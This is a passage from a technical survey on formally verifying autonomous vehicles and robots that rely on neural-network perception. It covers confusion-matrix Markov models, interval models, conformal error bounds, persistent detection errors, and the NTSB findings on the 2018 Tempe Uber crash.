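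Almost all of that 1% comes from right turns. After an unnecessary left turn, a second one is very unlikely, because the network never reported a left heading as right. The overall accuracy of 70% does not show this difference between left and right.

The figures apply to a coarse model, in which one turn shifts the aircraft by a whole interval in both heading and position. The model also treats position and heading errors as independent, although a single confusion matrix for position-heading pairs would avoid this assumption. But the analysis is fast. PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30 steps, and the size of the network does not affect the computing time.

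The study also tested a filter that checks the values of the network's internal neurons against rules associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another one, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. About 82% of the images passed, and accuracy on those images rose to 76% for heading and 66% for position. The calculated probabilities of leaving the taxiway or turning too far also fell.

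All these probabilities are estimates from a limited number of images, so the study used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the final result. Within two hours, FACT could not get beyond a horizon of four steps, and even this required leaving out every error that never occurred on the test images. An error that never occurred in 2,101 images, such as reporting a left heading as right, could still have a true rate of up to 0.14% at 95% confidence. In the one case where the study could run the analysis both with and without such errors, including them made very little difference.

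### One matrix for each condition

The taxiing study pooled images taken in different light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* split them into a bright and a dark set and found that TaxiNet reported the correct heading for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The paper built a separate confusion matrix for each condition and a Markov chain from each matrix.

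A scenario in this work is one condition that lasts for a fixed time, here 20 steps. Two objects summarise it. The vector b gives the probability of failure from each starting state, and the matrix A gives the probability of getting from each starting state to each final state without failing. For two scenarios in a row, the summaries combine as follows:

A = A₁ × A₂

b = b₁ + A₁ × b₂

The second formula adds the failures in the first scenario to those in the second among the aircraft that reached it. Once the summaries exist, evaluating any sequence of conditions takes only a few matrix multiplications. Computing the summaries for the aircraft took 80 seconds.

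| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

These are worst-case values for an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%. The pooled matrix overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it considerably in the dark. The order of the dark and bright stretches also affects the risk, presumably because a dark stretch leaves the aircraft off-centre when the bright one begins.

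If nobody knows the order in advance, a further rule gives an upper bound. One looks for a condition on the aircraft's starting state under which every scenario fails with a probability of at most ε, and which the surviving aircraft again satisfy at the end. The probability of failure over k scenarios is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

For bright scenarios alone, the rule works with ε = 0.01, so the bound for five scenarios is 4.9%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the paper used ε = 0.306, which raises the bound for five scenarios to 84%.

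The same method works for conditions other than light. In a second case study, of a simulated model race car with a laser sensor, each type of track segment had its own confusion matrix. The worst-case probability of failure was 34% for four left turns in a row, 7% for four right turns and zero for four straights, so the designers would know to work on left turns. The controller was always given the correct segment type, which a real car would have to work out from its sensors.

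### Counting what the planner needs

A confusion matrix for an object detector usually counts objects. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, argue that it should instead count whatever the planner bases its decisions on. In their example, a car must stop at a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. If three pedestrians are waiting and the detector finds one of them, the car stops as it should, but an ordinary confusion matrix records two misses.

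Their matrix therefore counts each image once, and its classes are combinations of statements such as "there is a pedestrian" and "there is an obstacle". They also build a separate matrix for every 10 m of distance, because detectors do better at close range and a miss at 80 m leaves time to recover.

The final version of the paper, *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection* (2023), applied this to the YOLOv3 detector and 85 driving scenes from the nuScenes data set. The detector found 31 of the 152 pedestrians within 10 m (20%). It reported a pedestrian in 27 of the 101 images that contained one at that range (27%).

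The calculated probability that the car meets all its requirements was only around 20%. The detector was trained on images from a different data set and used a single camera, and the analysis did not track objects between frames. Using a separate confusion matrix for each distance roughly doubled the probability at low speeds, and counting by image also raised it. With randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 1 once the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians.

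A higher figure is not necessarily more accurate, and the study did not compare any of its figures with real or simulated drives. Still, there is good reason to trust the distance-based matrices more, because a single matrix for all distances applies the same miss rate at 5 m as at 95 m, which is clearly wrong.

Better detection does not help with every requirement. Badithela and colleagues write that in their 2021 paper, *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, a detector that missed more objects did better on some safety requirements and worse on others. For example, a car that rarely detects pedestrians may also be less likely to stop at an empty crosswalk.

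### Choosing a controller that suits the errors

So far the controller has been fixed, but *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses confusion matrices to find a good one. Its method, DeepDECS, starts from a Markov chain that assumes perfect perception and has the controller's choices as parameters. It adds the perception errors to the chain, then searches for parameter values that meet the requirements and give the best trade-offs between the remaining goals.

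DeepDECS also runs one or more checks on each network output, such as whether the network's confidence is at least 80%, and builds a separate confusion matrix for each combination of check results. The controller can then act on an output that passed the checks and be more careful with one that failed.

The paper's running example is a robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller has the robot either proceed or wait and repeat the prediction. Of 49,000 test samples, 28,843 passed the confidence check. The network was right for 95% of these but only 56% of the others.

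| True situation | "Collision", passed | "Clear", passed | "Collision", failed | "Clear", failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 41.0% | 3.2% | 49.6% | 6.3% |
| Not on a collision course | 2.9% | 57.9% | 19.5% | 19.8% |

(These percentages follow the paper's formula, which divides by all samples with the same true situation. Its worked example divides only by those with the same check result, so the probabilities there add up to 2 instead of 1.)

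In the example, another agent is nearby 80% of the time, and a quarter of these encounters are on a collision course. Three simple controllers then compare as follows, if every new look is independent of the last:

| The robot proceeds | Collisions per waypoint | Average number of waits |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 20% | 0 |
| If the report is "clear" | 2.8% | 0.5 |
| If the report is "clear" and passed the check | 1.2% | 0.8 |

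The check more than halves the collisions but takes extra time. DeepDECS automatically searches for controllers that cover all such trade-offs, including ones that choose their actions at random with a suitable probability. Calinescu and colleagues tested it in simulation on this robot and on a system that keeps the driver of a partly automated car attentive.

They also proved that no controller with imperfect perception can outperform the best one with perfect perception, and that adding another check never makes the best available controller worse. The second result treats the probabilities in the matrices as exact. In practice, each additional check doubles the number of matrices, which leaves fewer samples for each and makes the estimates less certain. The guarantees apply only to the model, so the real robot may miss the requirements if the estimated probabilities are slightly too favourable.

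A follow-up, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), addresses changing surroundings. It measures the errors of an updated network and uses them to synthesise a new controller during operation.

### Intervals in place of single probabilities

In the braking example, the network recognised a near obstacle in 95 of 100 images. The true rate could easily be 90% or 98%. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) account for this uncertainty in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* by using an interval Markov decision process. In such a model, each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval, and the model checker calculates the lowest and highest probability of safety that these intervals permit. The controller and the dynamics may also have several possible next states without assigned probabilities. This is necessary because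 a car that is "25 to 30 m away" can end up in different distance bins depending on its exact position.

The perception component in their work only reports whether it detects an obstacle. They build its model in three steps.

**Binning.** The states are divided into bins, each covering, for example, 5 m of distance. The bins can have equal widths or contain equal numbers of test frames.

**Confidence intervals.** For each bin, they calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability. For 95 detections in 100 frames and 95% confidence, it runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. The lower end is the detection probability at which 95 or more detections would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the upper end is the one at which 95 or fewer would. A Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true value at least as often as the confidence level requires, whereas many other intervals for such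 data are approximations that can be too narrow.

All the intervals must be correct at the same time, so in the worst case their error probabilities add up (the union bound), as the failure rates of probabilistic contracts do. To keep the overall error probability at 5% with 20 bins, each interval can have an error probability of only 0.25%, which widens the interval for 95 detections in 100 frames to about 0.85 to 0.99.

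**Widening.** The interval covers the average detection probability in the bin, but the probability at the far end of the bin may be lower than at the near end. To estimate the difference, they fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the detections at all distances. If δ is the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values within the bin, the final interval is

[lower end − δ, upper end + δ]

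This is wide enough if the true detection probability varies by no more than δ within the bin. The average lies between the lowest and highest true values, so neither is more than δ from it.

Narrower bins widen the confidence intervals because there are more bins and each contains fewer frames, but wider bins need a larger δ.

The theorem then states that, with at least the chosen overall confidence, the true probability of safety lies between the model checker's lowest and highest values. It requires that the model of the controller and dynamics includes everything the real ones can do, and that δ covers the variation in every bin. The proof compares the real system and the model one step at a time. If the true detection probability lies within its interval, the model allows the real system's probabilities for the next state. This holds for every state if all the intervals contain the true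 probabilities.

Small uncertainties in a bin can greatly affect the result. The braking car crashes if the network reports a near obstacle as far three times in a row. With the interval from 0.89 to 0.98, the probability of three such errors is between about 0.000004 and 0.0014, so the upper bound is more than 300 times the lower bound.

### Tests on an emergency-braking system

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a car that approaches a stationary obstacle from 50 m away at 20 m/s and must stay more than 5 m from it. The controller applies no, light or full braking, and does not brake in frames without a detection.

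In one study, a random number generator replaced the detector. The detection probability followed an exact logistic curve, with a value of 50% at 35 m, so the true values were known. In the other, a version of the detector YOLO11 looked for a red Toyota Prius in the driving simulator CARLA. The data for the model were 181,000 frames from 500 runs at a constant 6 m/s. In another 500 runs with the braking system active, the car crashed 330 times, so the true crash probability is between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

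The table shows when each method's range for the probability of safety contained the value from these test runs.

| Model of the detector | Random number generator | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | Much like the next row, with narrower ranges | Never |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals without widening | Only with very small bins | Only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic regression | Almost the same result as the true probabilities | Not with small bins |
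| Full method | With all bin widths | With all bin widths |

The earlier studies of the crosswalk and the taxiing aircraft based their main results on observed frequencies. Observed frequencies failed in CARLA despite 181,000 frames, which is a good reason not to treat such results as guarantees. The full method's ranges always contained the true value, but with wide bins they were too wide to be very informative. In the first study, the ranges were still correct when δ was multiplied by 0.7, so some of the widening there was unnecessary.

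### Premises of the theorem

The intervals, like the measured precision of a learned contract, apply only to conditions similar to those in the test data. The CARLA study tested a modest change in conditions, since the model's data came from slow, steady runs and the crashes came from fast runs with braking.

The number of frames can also overstate how much evidence a bin contains. A 5 m bin in CARLA contained roughly 4,300 frames, but these came from 500 runs, with about nine nearly identical frames from each. Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independent frames. If the nine frames from a run usually agree, the bin holds little more information than 500 independent frames, and the interval should be about three times as wide.

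The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of variables. Distance alone needs a few dozen bins. If detection also depends on speed, sideways position and light, and each of the four variables has ten bins, there are 10,000 bins with an average of 18 frames each. Even if the network detected the obstacle in all 18 frames of a bin, the interval for that bin's detection probability would run from 0.49 to 1 at 95% confidence across all bins, before any widening.

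The assumption about δ is the hardest to justify. Cleaveland and colleagues do not prove it, but they report that it largely held in their case studies and leave the theory to future work. In the study with the random number generator, the true curve was logistic by design, which favours the method. In CARLA, the poor results of the regression's own confidence intervals suggest that the true curve had a different shape. The full method can tolerate some error in the curve as long as δ is large enough.

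A logistic curve can only rise or fall steadily with distance, so it misses local dips. Suppose the network detects the obstacle in 97% of frames between 25 and 30 m, but a reflection reduces this to 50% between 27 and 28 m. The average for the bin is about 88%. If the fitted curve changes by only five percentage points across the bin, the interval's lower end is a little below 83%, far above the true 50%. More frames would not help, because they only narrow the interval around the average. Engineers can look for such dips by splitting each bin and comparing the parts, but this finds only dips wider than the parts.

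## Conformal prediction for perception error bounds

The intervals for detection probabilities depend on an assumption about how detection varies within a bin. Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to compute a bound that holds for a new error with a chosen probability, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the errors' distribution.

Suppose engineers have N recorded errors from images that played no part in training the network. They choose a miss rate α, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position

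⌈(N + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 99 and α = 0.05, this is the 95th error. A new error brings the total to 100 and is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the 95th recorded error only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of this is at most 5%. If the formula gives a position above N, the bound is infinite. For α = 0.05, this happens with fewer than 19 errors.

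The new error is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 errors only if the errors are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

The 5% is an average over both the recorded errors and the new one. If engineers repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh recordings, the new error would exceed the bound in at most 5% of the repetitions. But with 99 recorded errors, about one set in 40 gives a bound that covers less than 90% of new errors. Because engineers usually calibrate only once, *Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version that holds with 99% confidence for the particular set they recorded. With 400 recordings and a permitted miss rate of 15%, this version requires calibrating at a miss rate of about 11%.

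### Whole drives instead of frames

The braking car takes ten frames a second, so recording 99 errors would take only ten seconds. But the frames of one drive are not exchangeable with those of the next, because errors within a drive tend to be similar. If a wet road makes the network less accurate throughout the next drive, almost every error in that drive may exceed the bound.

The usual solution is to score each drive by its largest error. If the drives start independently, under the same range of conditions and with the same controller, their scores are exchangeable, however closely the errors within a drive are related. Suppose engineers record the largest overestimate in the last 30 m of each of 99 drives, and the 95th smallest is 1.8 m. Then, with a probability of at least 95%, no overestimate in the last 30 m of a new drive will exceed 1.8 m. Adding 1.8 m to the threshold for perfect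 perception gives a threshold of 28.8 m.

One could also calculate a separate bound for each time step and add up the miss rates, which is the union bound again. For a total miss rate of 5% over 100 steps, each step can have a miss rate of only 0.05%. The bound at each step is finite only if the position ⌈(N + 1) × 0.9995⌉ is at most N, which requires at least 1,999 drives. With exactly 1,999 drives, that bound is the largest error any drive produced at that step. With one score per drive, a finite bound requires only 19 drives.

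### Bounds that vary with time or state

When each drive has a single score, one difficult moment determines the bound for the whole drive. Matthew Cleaveland and others published a method in 2024 that gives each time step t a weight w(t) and defines the score as the largest value of w(t) × error(t). If q is the calibrated bound on this score, the error at time t is at most q / w(t). A low weight at a difficult moment allows large errors there without loosening the bound at other times. An optimiser chooses the weights using a separate set of drives. If it used the calibration drives, their scores would tend to be lower than a new drive's score and would no longer be exchangeable with it.

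Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, argue that perception errors often depend more on the state than on time. They divide the states into regions and calculate a bound for each region from each run's largest error there. The regions' miss rates add up, but there are usually far fewer regions than time steps. With seven regions and a total miss rate of 5%, each region can have a miss rate of about 0.7%, and 139 runs through a region are enough for a finite bound.

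They choose the regions with a genetic algorithm. In the larger follow-up study by Geng and colleagues, the algorithm starts with 1,000 random divisions of the state space, keeps the better half, and replaces the rest by combining the ones it kept and randomly moving some of the cuts. It repeats this 100 times. A division scores well if the error bounds are small where the system spends most of its time, especially early in the run, because an overestimate of the reachable set grows from step to step. The algorithm can also give some regions a larger share of the 5% than others, which makes the bounds there tighter.

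The verification tool Verisig then computes the reachable sets. When a set crosses the border between two regions, it has to continue with each region's bound separately, and the number of such branches can grow exponentially. Geng and colleagues therefore limit the number of branches. When the limit is exceeded, they group branches whose sets have nearby centres and enclose each group in one larger set. The result is more conservative but still valid.

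They tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, the mountain-car problem, a car with a weak motor has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser sensor to take a corner. The table compares the settings that gave each method its smallest total reachable set.

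| | Mountain car, bounds by state | Mountain car, bounds by time | Racing car, bounds by state | Racing car, bounds by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Largest reachable set | 0.115 | 0.177 | – | – |
| Guaranteed distance from the wall | – | – | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Computing time | 256 h | 48 h | 213 h | 196 h |
| Test runs within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |

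For the mountain car, the bounds by state reduced the total size by 21% but took five times as long to compute. With only two or three regions, they did worse than the best bounds by time. The advantage looked larger in the study by Waite and colleagues, where the largest reachable set was about half the size of the one for bounds by time. That study used 100 runs to choose the time weights. When Geng and colleagues used 200, the difference shrank to about a third.

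For the racing car, the two methods were almost equal. No setting of the time-based method guaranteed a distance of more than 19.99 cm from the wall, and the other method improved on it by about a centimetre. This is probably because the racing car drives through the corner once at constant throttle, so the time largely determines its position, whereas the mountain car passes through the same positions more than once.

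Merging branches saved a lot of time. With a limit of 25 branches, the racing-car analysis took 49 hours but guaranteed a distance of only 9 cm from the wall. Raising the limit to 100 increased the time to 109 hours and the guaranteed distance to 20.95 cm. Raising it to 500 tripled the time without improving the distance, because the car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before the branches multiply.

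The network in Geng and colleagues' study was trained on images without blur, so they describe the blurred images as a test under distribution shift. But the calibration and test runs were blurred in the same way, so the study does not test what happens when conditions change after calibration. It is still useful because it shows that conformal bounds can work even when the network performs badly.

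### Planning with a calibrated bound

A controller or planner can also use a conformal bound directly. Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, place a grid over the state space and collect many noisy measurements at each grid state. They calculate a conformal bound for each of these states and take the largest. For states between grid points they add

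(a × b + 1) × r

where r is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid state, a limits how fast the measurement changes with the state, and b limits how fast the estimate changes with the measurement. The total goes into a barrier filter with a margin for estimation error. The filter chooses a new action before the vehicle can have moved far enough to use up the margin.

In simulation, a small car with a laser sensor drove along a corridor 1.5 m wide. With α = 0.25, 93 of 100 runs were safe, compared with 16 for an ordinary barrier filter. The theorem guarantees safety only with probability (1 − α)^m after m updates of the action, which is 6% after ten updates at α = 0.25. The bound was 0.34 and the margin 0.35, so at full speed the car needed a new action about every hundredth of a second, which makes the guaranteed probability practically zero over a 30-second run. Yang and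 colleagues also estimated the limits a and b from samples, so the estimates could be too low.

Mei and colleagues compute one calibration score per room for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, that has to cross rooms full of chairs. The robot detects the chairs with 3DETR, a pre-trained network that draws boxes around objects. A room's score is the smallest margin by which the boxes must grow to cover every visible chair from each of 400 sampled positions. With 400 simulated rooms and a permitted miss rate of 15%, the calibrated margin was 0.75 m. Because the score covers all the sampled positions, it doesn't matter which of them the planner later chooses.

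A margin of 0.75 m around every chair would block many rooms, but the robot can reduce it as it moves. If the enlarged boxes from every position contain the chairs, so does their overlap. The planner therefore treats a spot as occupied only if it was marked that way in every view so far, and the free space on its map grows quickly.

For comparison, Mei and colleagues calibrated a margin on the average over positions, which gave only 0.05 m. At every miss rate they tested, the robot's map then showed part of a chair as free space more often than permitted. They attribute this to the planner leading the robot to unfamiliar viewpoints. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a 15% miss rate per view adds up over the many views of a run even if the viewpoints have the same distribution as before. A further experiment does support their explanation. Collisions with the averaged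 margin increased as they made the shift in viewpoints larger.

They then tested both margins on the real robot, still using the calibration from simulation:

| | Rooms | Collisions, margin for all positions | Collisions, averaged margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed 0.4 m/s | 30 | 10% | 50% |
| Average speed 1.5 m/s | 15 | 20% | 66.7% |

The 20% collision rate is above the permitted 15%, but it represents only three collisions in 15 rooms. If the true rate were exactly 15%, three or more collisions would still occur about 40% of the time. In the fast runs, the robot reached its goal in eight of the 15 rooms with the larger margin and in five with the smaller one.

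The guarantee does not strictly apply to these real rooms because they contained four to eight chairs, whereas the simulated rooms had one to five, and a room's score depends on its worst-detected chair. The guarantee also requires that the obstacles do not move.

Other planners use sets of possible states. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) calibrate the perception component to return a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability. A component called a shield then restricts the agent's actions based on this set. Their case study is a system that guides aircraft on taxiways. In *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception*, Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2026) apply conformal prediction to a network that marks hazards in the scene, and use its output in a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning.

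### When the bound changes the controller

Suppose the engineers recorded their 99 drives with a cautious braking threshold of 40 m. In those drives, the car had already slowed to 15 m/s when it was 29 m from the obstacle. With the new threshold of 28.8 m, it reaches that point at 20 m/s, so the images may be more blurred. If the network now overestimates the distance by up to 3 m, it can report 29 m when the obstacle is 26 m away, and the car brakes one frame too late. The engineers calculated the 1.8 m bound correctly, but it applied to drives with the old threshold.

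This problem does not arise if engineers use the bound only to check the controller they used for the calibration runs. Waite, Geng and their colleagues explicitly assume this. But if the check fails and the engineers change the controller, they need to record new runs.

Engineers calculate the margin from errors that depend on the controller, but the controller itself depends on the margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) shows how badly this circular dependence can go wrong when the errors are in a model of the dynamics. Perception errors create the same circular dependence.

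In their example, a number x must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that a positive action raises x, but it actually lowers x. The calibration runs use a constant action of −0.3, so x always grows and every run is safe. With α = 0.1 and runs of two seconds, the recorded model errors give a margin of 1.34. The barrier condition with this margin requires a positive action, so x falls below zero in every run. The model error also exceeds 1.34 in every run, although the calibration was supposed to limit this to 10% of runs.

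The example proves that a conformal bound computed from safe runs can make a system unsafe when the controller uses it. It is an extreme case, since the model has the wrong sign, and a simple test would expose the error.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose to change the controller in small steps. After each change, engineers record new runs and calculate the conformal bound q for the current controller. The next margin has to satisfy

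new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

where κ limits how much the largest error in a run can change per unit of change in the margin. Suppose the old margin is 2 m and κ = 0.2. If the new runs give q = 3 m, the margin rises to 3.25 m. If they give q = 1 m, it falls only to 1.17 m. In both cases, the extra amount covers the errors that the change of controller may add. With κ below 1/3, the margin settles near a fixed value, apart from the uncertainty due to the limited number of runs.

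Calculating κ requires limits on how fast the dynamics, the model and the controller's actions can change, and κ grows exponentially with the length of the run. These limits would be hard to establish for a camera, because if the network misses an obstacle after a tiny change in position, the error jumps and κ has no finite value.

There are several other repairs, each with its own assumption:

| Repair | Main assumption |
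|---|---|
| Calibrate with the final controller | Nobody changes the controller afterwards |
| Calibrate for all relevant states in advance | Engineers can sample these states, and the surroundings come from the same source as before |
| Add an allowance at each change of controller | The effect of the change on the errors has a known limit |
| Give more weight to old runs that resemble new ones | The engineers know how much likelier each run is under the new controller |
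| Widen the bound to cover all distributions close to the old one | The new distribution is within a known distance of the old one |
| Adjust the bound during operation | The true value becomes known soon after each estimate |

Calibrating for all relevant states looks most promising for perception, because the bound then holds for any controller that stays within those states. Mei and colleagues do this with their sampled positions, and Yang and colleagues with their grid. The resulting bound is more conservative, since it has to cover the worst state even if the system rarely visits it. The sampled states also have to include every variable that affects the errors, so a list of positions is not enough if, for example, speed affects them too.

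Reweighting cannot help in states the old controller never reached, because there are no errors from those states to reweight. Even where errors were recorded, engineers usually have to estimate the weights, which can lower the probability that the bound holds.

Widening the bound can also allow for changes in the surroundings. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses this kind of robust conformal prediction to plan a safe path among other agents whose behaviour may change, for instance with traffic density or visibility. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends robust versions for the gap between simulated and real images. Choosing the distance is difficult because engineers can measure how far a particular set of new data is from the old, but have to guess how far future conditions will be.

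Adaptive conformal prediction raises the bound after a miss and lowers it when misses are rare. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies it to robots with unknown motion noise. A robot can detect a miss by comparing where it ended up with the prediction, but the braking car cannot, because it has no second sensor to measure the true distance. Adaptive methods control how often misses occur over a long period, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that this generally does not give a probability of safety for a single run. For the braking car, one miss at 26 m is enough to cause a crash before the bound can adjust.

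## Errors that persist over time

An error rate does not show how the errors are spread over time. If a network misses an obstacle in 10% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose the overall rate is still 10%, but each run of misses lasts ten frames on average. After a miss, the next frame is then also a miss with probability 0.9, and the probability that the network misses all of a given ten frames is

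0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.039

or about 4%. The braking car travels 20 m in that time. In the extreme case, the network never detects one obstacle in ten and always detects the other nine.

| Pattern of misses | 3 given frames all missed | 10 frames | 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Runs of ten frames on average | 8.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| All frames of an obstacle or none | 10% | 10% | 10% |

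A test that only counts misses would give all three networks the same score. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of detection gaps affected collisions much more than the detection rate did.

### Where persistence comes from

One source of persistent errors is an unchanging environment. If the sun is low when the car starts its approach, every frame has the same glare. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) consider why a system might misjudge the position of an oncoming car. They treat errors due to rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but errors due to that car's reflective surface as persistent, because the surface does not change.

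Successive images are also similar. When the braking car goes from 40 m to 38 m from the obstacle, the obstacle looks only about 5% larger, so a network that missed it in the first image will probably miss it in the second. A camera with a higher frame rate provides more images, but successive images are even more alike.

The third source is tracking, which links detections of the same object over time. A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection by predicting where the object has gone, but it can also carry an error into later frames. For example, if a tracking filter gives each new measurement a weight of 0.2, a single 5 m error shifts its estimate by 1 m, and the estimate is still 0.4 m off four frames later.

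### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the system classified her and where it expected her to go:

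| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
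| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the pedestrian when the car was about 107 m away and tracked her until the impact. To predict an object's path, it combined the object's previous positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But whenever its classification of her changed, the system ignored her previous positions and treated her as a new object. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

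The classification kept changing, but the error in the predicted path lasted for about four seconds. The system would have scored perfectly on a metric that only counted detections. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding a collision would have required harder braking than its design allowed. It then waited another second, a delay meant to prevent unnecessary braking after false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

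The tracking rule was one of several problems. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changes.

### Dependence on time and on state

Runs of errors do not always mean that one error makes the next more likely. Suppose a network misses 19% of distant obstacles and 1% of near ones, and each kind appears in half of all frames. The overall miss rate is 10%. After a miss, the obstacle is probably distant, so the network misses it again in the next frame about 18% of the time, even if misses at any given distance are independent.

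Errors that depend on the state, such as distance, are easy to model with a separate error rate for each distance. Glare is different because it can cause several misses in a row at a distance where the network usually does well. To find errors that persist over time, engineers can compare frames from the same narrow range of distances and check whether misses are more common after a miss than after a detection. They need complete recordings for this because shuffled images do not show the order of the frames.

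The distinction also depends on what the model includes in the state. If the state includes lighting, errors caused by glare become state-dependent. This only works for conditions that engineers have identified and can label.

### Models with memory

The simplest model of persistent misses is a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed". If a is the probability of going from detected to missed in one frame, and b the probability of going back, then

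miss rate = a / (a + b)

average length of a gap = 1 / b

The example with a 10% miss rate and ten-frame gaps has a = 1/90 and b = 1/10. In this model, a gap is equally likely to end at every frame, however long it has lasted, which is unrealistic for an obstacle that the network never recognises.

A hidden Markov model adds a condition that nobody observes directly, such as glare, which changes slowly and has its own error rate. Engineers can also use the model to smooth a noisy signal, but the smoothing has to match the timescale of the problem. In *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention* (2026), smoothing helped detect sensor faults more accurately, but it also made the brief flicker of raindrops look like lasting faults.

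For errors in a continuous quantity such as distance, an autoregressive model predicts each error from the previous one:

error now = r × previous error + new random noise

With independent errors (r = 0) and a typical error of 1 m, averaging ten frames reduces the typical error to 0.32 m. With r = 0.9, it falls only to 0.85 m, so a filter designed for independent errors would greatly underestimate its remaining error. According to the review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), nonlinear models describe how camera errors develop over time more accurately than linear ones, and recurrent neural networks can capture long-term dependence.

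Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, use a two-state chain in a stability proof for a car that follows another at a set distance. In normal operation, the car measures the distance and the relative speed with random noise. During a misdetection, it has only a noisier measurement of the relative speed, so it can match the other car's speed but cannot correct the distance.

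The proof uses a measure V of the car's deviation from its intended distance and speed, with a different formula for each of the two modes. Apart from the effect of the noise, V has to fall on average in both:

change of V within the mode + q × (V in the other mode − V in this mode) < 0

where q is the rate at which the system switches to the other mode. V may therefore rise within a mode if a switch to the other one lowers it enough and comes soon enough. If the condition holds, the average squared deviation stays bounded. Yan and colleagues also give a method for finding controllers that satisfy the condition and keep the bound small.

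A simulation study compared a new controller with three common driving methods. When misdetections occurred 11% of the time and the car ahead drove at constant speed, all four kept the following distance stable. When misdetections occurred 43% of the time and the car ahead kept changing speed, only the new controller kept the distance stable, and the other methods led to collisions.

The average gap lasted a quarter of a second in both tests. The harder test had more frequent gaps but not longer ones, so it does not show how the controller would handle a persistent failure. The controller also uses different settings in the two modes, so it must detect when it has missed the car ahead. A bound on the average squared deviation is much weaker than a guarantee against collisions. The intended distance in these tests was 5 m, so a bound of 4 m² would still allow a collision probability of up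 to 16% at any given moment.

Yan and colleagues note that their method assumes known switching rates, although real rates may vary with weather, traffic and light. The method also omits constant bias, which *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds to the model.

### Why confusion matrices need independent errors

A Markov chain built from a confusion matrix draws a new report at every step, using only the probabilities for the current true state. It does not track whether the previous report was wrong.

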